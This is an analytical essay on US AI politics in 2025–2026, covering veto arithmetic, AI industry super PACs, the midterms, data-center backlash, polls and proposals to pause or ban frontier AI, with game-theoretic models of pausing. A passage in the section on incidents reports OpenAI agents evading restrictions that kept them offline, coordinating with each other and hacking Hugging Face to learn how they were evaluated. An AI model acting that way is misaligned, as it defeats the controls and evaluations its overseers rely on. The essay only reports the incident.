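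If *p* is the chance that Congress passes a bill, *s* the chance that the president signs it, and *v* the chance that Congress overrides a veto, then

P(law) = *p* × [*s* + (1 − *s*) × *v*].

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *s* is 0.1 and *v* is 0.05, so the part in brackets is 0.145. If an election raises the chance of passage from 0.3 to 0.8, the chance of a law rises from about 4% to about 12%. Even a bill that was certain to pass Congress would have less than a 15% chance of becoming law. A campaign could therefore change the minds of many legislators and still leave a law unlikely.

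The veto power comes from the Constitution, and no campaign will remove it in two years, but how Trump uses it is a soft constraint. He has not ruled out all oversight of frontier models, and he signed an order for voluntary federal reviews of new ones days before the Obernolte-Trahan draft. An incident, a deal with Congress or advice from people he trusts might persuade him to accept more. But he can't run for another term, so voters have less power over him than over most legislators.

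The veto also makes floor preemption, which lets stricter state laws survive, a difficult choice for supporters of regulation. It makes the FRONTIER Act easier for Democrats and state officials to support, but it removes much of what the White House wanted from a national standard and might make Trump less likely to sign. In the formula, floor preemption raises *p* but lowers *s*. A sponsor who expects a veto might weaken the bill to get a signature, or pass a strong one anyway and campaign on the veto in 2028. If the strong bill is vetoed, its failure could look like evidence that strict rules are infeasible, even if Congress had become willing to pass them.

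Congress can sometimes get around this by attaching a measure to a bill the president wants to sign, since he cannot veto one part and keep the rest. In November 2026, leaders of both parties in the House supported adding limits on chip exports to the annual defense bill. Congress could add AI safety duties to a bill in the same way, but it could also add preemption. Supporters of preemption have already tried this twice, and a president who wants a weak national standard can ask for one in exchange for his signature.

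## Do elections and local fights over data centers change politicians' expectations?

Most members of Congress worry much more about their next election than about a presidential veto. Starting in 2025, technology investors tried to use that worry against AI regulation by raising large sums to spend on congressional races. Meanwhile, residents in many parts of the country fought the data centers used to train and run AI models, and their opposition gave politicians a reason to fear looking too close to the industry.

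### How money works as a threat

A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as it doesn't give money to candidates or coordinate with them. A group with enough money can influence legislators without spending much of it. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) models an interest group that looks at both candidates' positions before deciding whom to fund. A candidate who opposes the group may lose its support and also see the money go to her opponent. *Political Threats and Patterns of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2004) presents an earlier version of the model and compares it to a prisoner's dilemma. In that version, if the race is close enough, both candidates end up supporting the group, and the group pays neither of them.

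A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Two candidates each have a 50% chance of winning. Voters like AI audits, so opposing audits lowers a candidate's chance by 2 points. But if only one candidate opposes them, a super PAC will buy ads that raise her chance by 5 points, leaving her with a 53% chance and her rival with 47%. Each candidate does 3 points better by opposing audits, whatever the other does, so both oppose them. Neither candidate then supports audits, and the race is tied again without the super PAC having spent anything.

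The threat works when

*m* > *c*,

where *m* is what the group's money is worth to a candidate and *c* is what she loses by taking its side. Public contestation can raise *c*, and a rival super PAC can lower *m* by paying for replies.

Candidates also have to believe that the group will carry out its threat. One or two expensive defeats may be enough to make other candidates accommodate the group before it spends against them. The crypto industry's super PAC, Fairshake, provided the model. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) reports that Fairshake put about $200 million into the 2024 elections and that a major crypto bill later became law. Other industries had reason to think the money produced the law, though it may not have.

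### Two networks of AI money

The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with money from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among others. It wants a single national framework for AI in place of differing state laws. According to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*, the group threatened to run negative ads against candidates whose AI policies would "stifle innovation" or help China.

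The network raised $125 million in 2025, enough for about fifteen campaigns of the size it later ran in New York. If fifty House members sponsored an audit bill together, most of them would not face such a campaign, but a lone sponsor probably would. The threat is therefore greatest for early supporters, who in Granovetter's threshold model must act before others will join.

Many of the network's ads don't mention AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) describes a plan to talk about subjects such as immigration and economic opportunity instead. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that one of the network's super PACs spent about $372,000 in Texas on an ad that called Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". When ads like this defeat a candidate, other politicians learn that the network can win races, but not that voters dislike AI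 rules.

Public First, which launched a few months later, supports candidates who want stricter rules. Its associated nonprofit, Public First Action, had raised $80 million by the summer of 2026, half of it from Anthropic (Scripps News, *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, 2026). Anthropic said it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while others funded opponents of regulation. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that the company barred the use of its money on elections, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million himself. The restriction may matter less than it seems to, because Anthropic's gift can pay for public education that other donors would otherwise have funded, and their money could then go to elections. The rules would also bind Anthropic, so it has a commercial stake in them, as the donors on the other side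 do.

The two networks are closer on policy than their ads suggest. Both accept some rules, and they disagree mainly about whether federal law should override state AI laws. Leading the Future supported the final version of New York's RAISE Act, CNBC reports, while it campaigned against a legislator who had wanted a stronger bill.

### The Bores primary

That legislator was Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who ran in the Democratic primary for a US House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future announced in November 2025 that it would try to stop him. According to NDTV Profit (2026), it spent about $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. Politico puts Public First's spending at about $12 million and the total for all the groups on his side at more than $18 million. Bores narrowly lost in June 2026, finishing second of five candidates.

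The side that spent less won, so it is hard to attribute Bores's defeat to money. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that favors regulation, said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks and that they made him famous. If so, *m* was negative for his rivals. But the $15 million spent supporting him would also have made him better known. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the industry group Chamber of Progress, thought supporters of regulation were just making excuses for losing.

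The primary also gave voters little chance to reject AI regulation, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers. A legislator in another state could conclude that it is safe to vote for an AI bill but risky to become its best-known author, which would still deter sponsors.

Leading the Future didn't celebrate its target's defeat, and a person familiar with its strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he wouldn't give again. Attacks that drive away the group's donors are hard to repeat, so the threat of another one became less credible even though the candidate had lost.

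### The November results

In the November 3 midterms, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won, with two races still uncalled when NDTV Profit reported the count. Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million. Public First said it had spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a total of $79 million from all AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. That is less than the two networks' combined totals, which probably include other kinds of spending.

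The 41 wins say little about the network's power, because most of its candidates were in safe seats. A better measure compares its wins with the number its candidates would have won anyway:

effect = wins − (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*₄₈),

where each *p* is one candidate's chance of winning without the money. Suppose that 40 of the 48 had a 97% chance and the other 8 had a 50% chance. They would have won 42.8 races on average with no help at all, which is slightly more than they did win. (The chances are invented, but they aren't extreme for safe seats.) Chamon and Kaplan predict that special interests will mainly fund candidates who are going to win easily, so this pattern of giving doesn't show that the threat was empty either.

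Money can matter more in a safe seat's primary, which often decides who holds the seat. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries, and only one had lost. But many were already ahead, and Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026) lists several with the president's endorsement. *Election results*, a tracker by the writer Molly White, offers a clue about the harder races. It shows that crypto and AI money, taken together, achieved its goal in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, but that only 72% of the dollars went to the winning side, because the biggest expenditures did worse than the small ones.

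They did even worse in November. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted twelve competitive races decided by the next morning, and the side with crypto and AI money had lost nine of them. The count includes Ohio, which drew $64 million of crypto money, and it treats a defeat for Public First as a defeat for AI money in general. The table shows contested races in which one of the two AI networks spent money.

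| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million from groups linked to Leading the Future, for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Montana, 1st District | About $590,000 from Leading the Future, for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 from Leading the Future, for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary | Buckhout lost in November |
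| Florida, 25th District | Over $300,000 from Leading the Future, for Jared Moskowitz (D) in the primaries | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 from Public First, against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 from Public First, for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Marques lost in November |

The Democrat won all six races, so party was a better predictor of the results than which network had backed each candidate.

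### What voters said about AI

An NBC News exit poll asked people how much data centers had mattered to their vote for Congress. According to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, 23% called them "crucial" and another 33% called them a "major" factor, for a total of 56%. Other outlets, including The Free Press Journal in *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, describe the same 56% as referring to "AI and data centers". The difference matters because a voter who is angry about a building next door may have no view on AI models. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that in the separate CBS exit poll, "AI data centers" were also a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue.

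Voters could call any number of issues "major," and about nine in ten said this of government corruption and of the cost of living, according to CBS News (2026). When NBC asked for the country's single most important problem, 39% chose the economy and 33% the state of democracy. AI wasn't among the six options, so we don't know how many would have put it first (Adevărul, *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump*, 2026). A Marquette poll before the election found strong opposition to data centers in Wisconsin, but voters there ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

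In April, only 6% of the senior congressional staff surveyed for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) named AI and data centers among the three issues that would matter most to voters, while 93% named inflation. The survey is a rare direct measurement of what people in Congress expected. The exit polls don't prove the staff wrong, since an issue can be a major factor for most voters and still be in few people's top three. Asking the same staff the same question about 2028 would show whether the election changed their expectations.

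### Data centers on the ballot

Public opinion on data centers turned quickly. A Heatmap poll in September 2025 found 44% of Americans in favor of building them and 42% against, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). By May 2026, Gallup found that 70% opposed having one in their own area. (People often object to things near their homes that they accept elsewhere, so part of the gap comes from the question.)

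Truthout's *Leaked Memo Shows Republicans Begging AI Companies to Fix Public Hatred* (2026) reports that local campaigns blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects in the first three months of 2026. That is about 2.5% of the roughly 3,000 that TechRadar's *This has become a sleeper issue for the entire election cycle* describes as proposed or under construction. The campaigns barely slowed the industry as a whole, but many mayors and council members have now seen local opposition block or delay a project.

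In November, voters decided directly on data center restrictions. Ballotpedia and CNBC counted 41 local measures in ten states, 21 of them in Ohio. The side that wanted restrictions won all but one, losing in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of industrial projects. But NDTV Profit reported that 43 cities voted for restrictions, while the tracker Data Centers on the Ballot listed 33 measures as passed or leading late on election night, with about a dozen still uncounted. The count of 41 also uses a loose definition. It includes a Kansas measure on battery storage, and some of the other measures banned data centers outright while some only advised officials to act.

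These votes are better evidence of voters' views on data centers than any candidate's victory, because no party label or rival issue was attached to them. But they don't represent the whole country, since a question about data centers usually gets on the ballot where many residents are already upset.

### A national swing

Several Democrats who campaigned against data centers won offices that Republicans had held. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio from Jon Husted, whom Brown's ads had presented as the face of the industry. Gina Hinojosa was elected governor of Texas after promising a moratorium on data center construction, and Keisha Lance Bottoms was elected governor of Georgia after running partly on a moratorium.

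Candidates who campaigned on data centers might have won anyway. CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on President Trump, whose approval was 38% in its early exit polls, and reported that voters unhappy with the economy backed Democrats. A Democrat won the Senate seat in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. A swing that large would have been enough to elect many candidates who never mentioned data centers.

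*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) argues that the issue contributed to the Democrats' win. In its August survey of 1,000 adults, opponents of data centers preferred the local Democratic House candidate by 48% to 25%, and some association remained after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. However, some people may have turned against data centers because politicians they already liked had done so. Most Republicans in the CBS poll also opposed having a new data center nearby, but only an estimated 6% of Republicans voted for a Democrat, compared with 5% in 2024, according to *Beyond Midterm's 'Blue Wave,' Voter Perceptions Of Both Parties Are Changing* (The National Memo, 2026). Data centers therefore can't have converted many Republicans, though they could have swayed independents or kept some Republicans at home.

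The issue probably helped in some close races but decided few. Comparing vote swings in places that had fought over a data center with those in otherwise similar places would give a better estimate. But politicians' expectations may depend less on the actual effect than on what they believe it was.

### Signs that expectations changed

In August, the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee warned AI companies in a memo that if Husted lost the Ohio race and data centers got the blame, politicians elsewhere "will not go near the next one". *GOP warns AI companies that data centers are politically radioactive* (Isenstadt, 2026) first reported the memo. Mother Jones' *Republicans are realizing that no one wants data centers* (2026) adds that the committee suggested accepting local votes on new projects while opposing a full pause. The committee had a reason to sound alarmed, because it wanted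 the companies to repair the industry's image, but it was also telling allies something they didn't want to hear.

Several Republicans then publicly distanced themselves from the industry, even though Trump still supported data centers. Newsweek's *Republicans Turn on Data Centers After GOP Warns of Election Risk* (2026) reports that Mike Rogers, a Senate candidate in Michigan, called for a one-year moratorium in the state, and that Representative Tom Barrett introduced a bill to protect local control. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had promised to make his state the "epicenter of AI development", said it would stop issuing permits, but the advocacy group Public Citizen found that it was still issuing some. Rogers and Abbott both lost their elections.

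The super PACs' behavior changed too, but the reason is less clear. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) said the biggest spending might lie ahead. Instead, Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance observers told him that the industry had realized how unpopular it was. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

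Leading the Future's own explanation, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, is that money has more effect in primaries, where voters know less about the candidates. This is self-serving but has some support, because Public First also largely withdrew from general elections (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*), although it had no reason to fear voters who wanted more regulation. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election and says it will spend again in 2028.

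Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist who co-chairs her firm's technology practice, told Miller and colleagues that one of the industry's main arguments, "beat China", had not resonated "at all" in places where it needed to. That is one person's reading of the results, but politicians who share it will find the race with China a less useful excuse for opposing a bill.

Some winners announced plans. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said the new House majority must make protecting people from "AI billionaires" a top priority, and Senator Ed Markey promised subpoenas. Representative Valerie Foushee, whom Public First had backed, wanted federal transparency rules and technical standards for generative AI. Even some of the candidates Leading the Future had backed disagreed with it. Ben McAdams of Utah called for federal guardrails, and Florida's governor-elect, Byron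 Donalds, endorsed state AI rules after the network had spent over $2 million on ads for him.

These statements are mainly about what politicians will try. A committee chair can issue subpoenas without the Senate or the president, and calling for guardrails is easy. Representative Trahan's switch to floor preemption fits this pattern. The obstacles in the Senate and the White House remained, so the election seems to have raised P(try) much more than P(success | try).

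### From electricity bills to model safety

Some evidence connects opposition to data centers with worries about AI itself, including what the models might do. Common Dreams' *Leaked GOP Memo Warns Big Tech That AI Data Centers as Popular* (2026) reports that internal industry and Republican polls suggested data centers had become "a proxy for feelings about AI". CBS News found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed having a data center nearby, while those who expected it to help were more open to the idea. In an October poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction.

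But few of them give that as their reason. When the survey in Talking Points Memo let people explain their opposition in their own words, 28% of answers mentioned environmental damage, 15% quality of life, 13% distrust of AI or its industry, and 10% utility costs. The utility figure is surprisingly low, given that 77% of people in the Reuters/Ipsos survey cited by Brookings said they worried that data centers would raise their electricity rates. People readily agree with a worry when a pollster names it, so the large majorities who see a high risk of hacking may be less concerned than they appear.

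Politicians' responses also suggest that anger over data centers doesn't carry over to AI regulation by itself. Abbott stopped permits, Barrett's bill concerned local control, and Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, signed an order on data center development. The Republican memo recommended making data centers pay for their own utilities. None of these measures would require a company to test an AI model. Politicians who want to connect the two issues have to do it deliberately, as Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez did with a bill to halt data center construction until Congress regulates AI.

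The data center fights could still help safety legislation without changing what anyone thinks about AI models. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, both won House seats in November. They can propose audits before voters in Ohio care about them, but they need colleagues who are no longer afraid of the industry. A member who has watched the industry lose 40 of 41 local votes has less reason to fear it.

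## Can a pause or ban on frontier AI become a feasible option?

A House member who no longer fears the industry might vote for an audit law and still think a pause is impossible. A pause faces the objections about enforcement, votes and rivals all at once. If contestation can make a pause feasible, it can probably do the same for milder measures, though those might be feasible even if a pause is not.

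### An option that its natural supporters dismissed

For years, even people who expected AI to kill everyone rarely proposed slowing it down. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complained of a double standard. Some of these people had spent 15 years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, but ruled out slowing AI because it would mean coordinating too many people. Grace did not firmly endorse slowing down, but she thought "probably" was a sensible first guess and that the idea deserved serious consideration before anyone dismissed it.

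Her main evidence is that people often hold back valuable technologies, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. Countries barely pursue cloning or genetically modifying people, though no explicit agreement between them explains this restraint. Stigma, similar local laws and shared information about a danger can produce restraint without a world government. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has also collected historical cases of technological restraint.

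These cases refute the claim that nobody can stop a profitable technology. They are weaker evidence about frontier AI, which promises both large profits soon and a military advantage. Nuclear weapons also promised a military advantage, and the leading powers built them. Restraint can also do harm, and a precaution can last for decades. To show that restraint is common, Grace notes that US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

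### From an open letter to a bill

Three months after Grace's essay, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the open letter that asked developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elmore recalls that the idea polled well, but that AI safety experts told her this didn't matter because the issue wasn't salient to the public. In October 2025, the institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be developed safely. The statement didn't seek to restrict existing kinds of AI, but it replaced the six-month minimum with conditions that might never be met.

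The protests remained small. Organizers counted 500 people over the whole day at the London march in February 2026, while a protest by the campaign group PauseAI the previous summer had drawn a few dozen, according to Transformer. Not all the marchers came to demand a pause. Pull the Plug, which organized the march with PauseAI, wanted legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how companies develop AI, and many marchers were worried about AI's effects on art or water.

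Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes a San Francisco protest on March 21, 2026, that drew about 200 people, compared with about 25 at earlier American protests over AI safety. Its head organizer, Michaël Trazzi, cared more about making a demand that AI companies' employees and leaders could support than about attracting the largest possible crowd, so he asked each company to pause on condition that the others did. He had made a similar demand in September 2025, during a two-and-a-half-week hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office. Four months later, a journalist asked DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, whether he would advocate a pause if every other company joined. "I think so," he replied. The answer committed him to very little, but it gave other companies some information about what he might do.

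Four days after the San Francisco protest, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill to halt data center construction. NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* reported that the bill was still in committee after the midterms. A halt to construction would take effect slowly, because developers could keep training models in their existing data centers. One banker told NDTV that capacity already under construction should keep model upgrades on track through 2028.

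Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban AI that surpasses people at most cognitive tasks or could destroy or disempower humanity. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version would also pause work on any system trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. After that, companies would need a federal charter and approval for each release. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* reports that executives who violated the ban could face 20 years in prison.

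| Demand | What would stop | When it could resume |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | After scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| San Francisco protest, 2026 | Frontier development, if every company agrees | Details left open |
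| Data center bill, 2026 | Construction of data centers | After Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation |
| Sanders-Casar bill, 2026: pause | Work on systems above 10^25 operations | Once a new department has its staff and rules |
| Sanders-Casar bill, 2026: ban | Development of superintelligence | Never |

The length of the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill would depend on how fast the president filled the new department's posts and whether Congress paid for them. The ban has a harder problem, because regulators would have to recognize a superintelligence before anyone finished building it, and some of a model's abilities become clear only when people test it.

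The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave the bill "long odds" in the Republican Congress. After the midterms, Representative Yassamin Ansari wanted Democrats to put a pause and a ban at the top of their agenda, and Sanders called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech on December 2. Only the president can formally declare a national emergency (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*), but Sanders will have a Senate majority behind him when he tries again in January.

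That majority agrees on much less than a pause. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* describes Democrats as united on the need for guardrails but divided over licensing, federal charters and liability. Hashim (2026) was unusually optimistic about legislation after the election. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, he predicted a law requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models and thought data center moratoria might be possible, but even he did not predict a halt to frontier development.

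### What the polls asked

Most Americans say that AI is moving too fast. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which 55% to 77% of respondents said this or wanted companies to slow down or stop.

| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Economist/YouGov, October 2–5 | Whether AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly | 71% too quickly |
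| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | Whether AI technology in the US is developing too fast, not fast enough or about right | 64% too fast |
| Quinnipiac, September 24–27 | Whether companies should stop or slow work on powerful AI "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace, or move faster | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| CBS News/YouGov, September 16–18 | What US companies should do about the speed of AI research and development | 12% stop, 43% slow down |
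| Fox News, January 23–26 | Whether the use of AI is moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 59% too quickly |

Only Quinnipiac and CBS asked what companies should do. Quinnipiac found much more support for stopping, probably in part because its question gave a reason to stop and implied that work could resume later. But "stop" fell well short of a majority in both polls.

Someone can think AI is moving too fast without wanting a law against developing it. A person who answered "slow down" might be satisfied with compulsory audits. The pollsters didn't tell people that a pause might delay a new medicine, or ask whether America should stop if China didn't. In three of the four polls that published results by party, most Republicans said AI was moving too fast. The exception was the CBS poll, in which 41% of Republicans wanted companies to slow down or stop. Some Republicans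 may dislike the pace of AI but not want companies to slow down.

Few people seem likely to vote on the issue. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which half said AI was moving too fast, but AI came last on a list of 13 issues they cared about. The poll was for a new organization launched by Alex Bores, who presumably wanted AI to rank higher. The ranking conflicts with Elmore's claim that Americans rank AI danger above abortion or guns. A legislator could accept every number in the table and still see little electoral risk in opposing a pause.

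### Incidents, company leaders and protesters

In January, six months before the year's most alarming incident, the Fox News poll found a majority worried about the pace of AI. The incident can't have created that majority, though it may have enlarged it.

In July, more than a thousand OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, got around restrictions meant to keep them off the internet. In *Pause AI Development NOW*, Sanders (2026) recounts how they sent each other tens of thousands of messages and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being evaluated. By October, Anthropic's and Meta's agents had also intruded on other organizations' systems.

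Politicians cited the July incident. When Sanders called for a pause in September, he began with the agents' messages to each other. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act days after OpenAI disclosed the incident. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler also cited the incident when they announced a bill on overseeing AI agents.

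The incident therefore explains the timing of these proposals better than the protests do. It doesn't explain why their content differed. Lieu and Moran wanted developers to be able to shut models down, Gottheimer and Lawler wanted federal guidelines, and Sanders wanted a pause. If Kingdon is right, each attached a solution he already liked to a new problem. Campaigners had spent three years making a pause familiar, so contestation may have helped determine what Sanders asked for. But he had wanted to halt data centers since March, and there is no direct evidence that he got the idea of a pause from protesters.

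Company leaders are a third possible cause. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June, before the Hugging Face incident, Dario Amodei called for mandatory testing. On September 12 he called for slower development, and Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed. On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he also wanted the government to have the power to halt development temporarily. Altman and Brockman argued the same day for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities.

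When the heads of rival companies say they want to slow down, others in the industry find it harder to call the idea absurd. These leaders could also be hoping to shape the rules or appear responsible to investors. Anthropic had been public for less than two weeks when Amodei announced the delay, and its shares rose more than 10% that day. Investors evidently didn't punish the delay much, though the rise doesn't show that they liked it, because the shares had fallen the week before.

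Contestation may also have contributed to the leaders' change of position through their employees. Trazzi aimed his protest at Anthropic's employees, many people at AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", and employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill. Protesters could have influenced employees, who then pressed their bosses. However, these employees also saw the newest models before anyone else and might have become alarmed without any protest. Interviews with the signers about when and why they began to worry would help separate the two explanations.

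### The president's answer

None of this persuaded President Trump. He called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". At the United Nations in September, he rejected international regulation of AI. His Executive Order 14409 includes some measures on national security risks but rules out compulsory licensing before companies release new models.

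On September 29, Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although NDTV Profit reported that Trump considers it "morally binding". The accord may make careful practices more common, but it doesn't commit anyone to a pause. It could make a pause less likely if politicians who want to avoid legislating can say that the companies have already agreed to act responsibly.

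After the midterms, Trump reminded Congress that he could veto its bills. The National's *Will Democrats stop Trump's 'flourishing' AI and data centre policies?* (2026) quotes an investment strategist who expected him to veto a federal data center moratorium immediately. A pause on frontier AI development would face the same veto unless he changed his mind about the danger of AI or the race to build it.

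### When trust is enough

The earlier example of two governments that distrust each other also applies to two developers, and extending it shows what verification and enforcement would add. The invented numbers below show what one side gets.

| Its choice | If the other pauses | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Let *q* be the chance it gives to the other pausing. Pausing is the better choice when

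4*q* > 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*),

which means when *q* is greater than 2/3. If each side puts the chance at 60%, both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 4 they would get by pausing together. Raising each side's estimate to 70% would be enough to make both pause. Neither would need to change its goals, and nobody would have to punish anyone. In this situation, public promises to pause if others do, like Hassabis's cautious "I think so", could make a real difference.

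If the payoff for racing against a pauser is 5 instead of 3, trust is again not enough, because no value of *q* makes pausing the better choice. Other developers could then not rely on a developer's promise to pause if they did.

Verification helps in the first situation because, if inspectors detect a breach early, a side that paused alone can resume before it falls far behind. That might raise the payoff from pausing alone from 0 to 1, and pausing would then make sense once *q* is above 1/2. The same change doesn't help in the second situation, because racing still has the higher payoff whatever *q* is.

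Enforcement can change that by penalizing a side that races while the other pauses. A penalty of 2 would reduce the payoff for doing so from 5 to 3 and restore the first situation. If inspectors caught only half of all breaches, the penalty would have to be 4 to have the same average effect.

For companies in one country, the government can supply the penalty. Anthropic and OpenAI describe their position in terms that fit the second situation, or at least a fear of it. Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) quotes him as saying that only law can ensure widespread compliance. OpenAI paused most work on its most capable models in September and said that this had a competitive cost. It wants common standards so that careful companies don't lose out to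 faster ones, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*

Governments have nobody above them to impose a penalty, so they have to threaten each other or change what each thinks it would gain by racing. Grace's essay shows how much this depends on beliefs about danger. In one of her models, building powerful AI costs 1, a lone builder takes 10 from the other side, and everyone loses 10 if the AI turns out to be catastrophic. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if anyone builds. A lone builder can then expect

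−1 + 10(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 9 − 20*p*,

compared with 0 if nobody builds. Below a *p* of 0.45, each side should build whatever the other does. Between 0.45 and 0.9, each should do whatever it expects the other to do, and above 0.9 neither should build even if the other does. Grace worked through three values of *p* and stressed that her payoffs were made up. (Extinction would be far worse than ten times the cost of building AI, so the real cut-offs would probably be lower.)

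Trump's remarks suggest that he puts *p* close to zero. If so, proof that China was willing to pause would not persuade him to do the same, because he would still want to win. Evidence that AI itself is dangerous might persuade him. Sanders, who thinks the danger is high, compares the problem to the nuclear treaties that Ronald Reagan negotiated with the Soviet Union. That comparison is reasonable if both governments fear the technology, but Washington does not.

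### A window that may be closing

Waiting for politicians to change their minds could cost supporters of a pause the means to carry it out. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI if they later decide that they must. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors an international halt. His analysis assumes a plan with these parts:

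1. Governments prohibit training above a set amount of computing power.
2. They move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers and track new chips from the factory.
3. They restrict research that would let people train dangerous models with less computing power.
4. Each country lets others verify that it is complying.

People could go on using existing models, which would make the plan less costly and easier to defend.

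The plan depends on training being hard to hide. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips, but a small cluster can run it afterwards. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed for training. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If training a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips today, in two years it would take about 1,100 at the slow rate, which inspectors might find, or about 3 at the fast rate, which they would have little hope of finding.

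Deleting a dangerous model may not reassure anyone. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody can reliably prove to a rival that no copies remain. Barnett therefore thinks governments need to act before such a model exists, and warns that they will get no clear signal when time is running out.

He also rates how reversible each development would be. He considers political obstacles, such as corporate lobbying and governments' refusal to accept inspections, reversible, but better algorithms and the release of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. A pause could therefore become more popular and less workable at the same time. Contestation might eventually remove the political obstacles, but by then the technical ones could be close to hard constraints.

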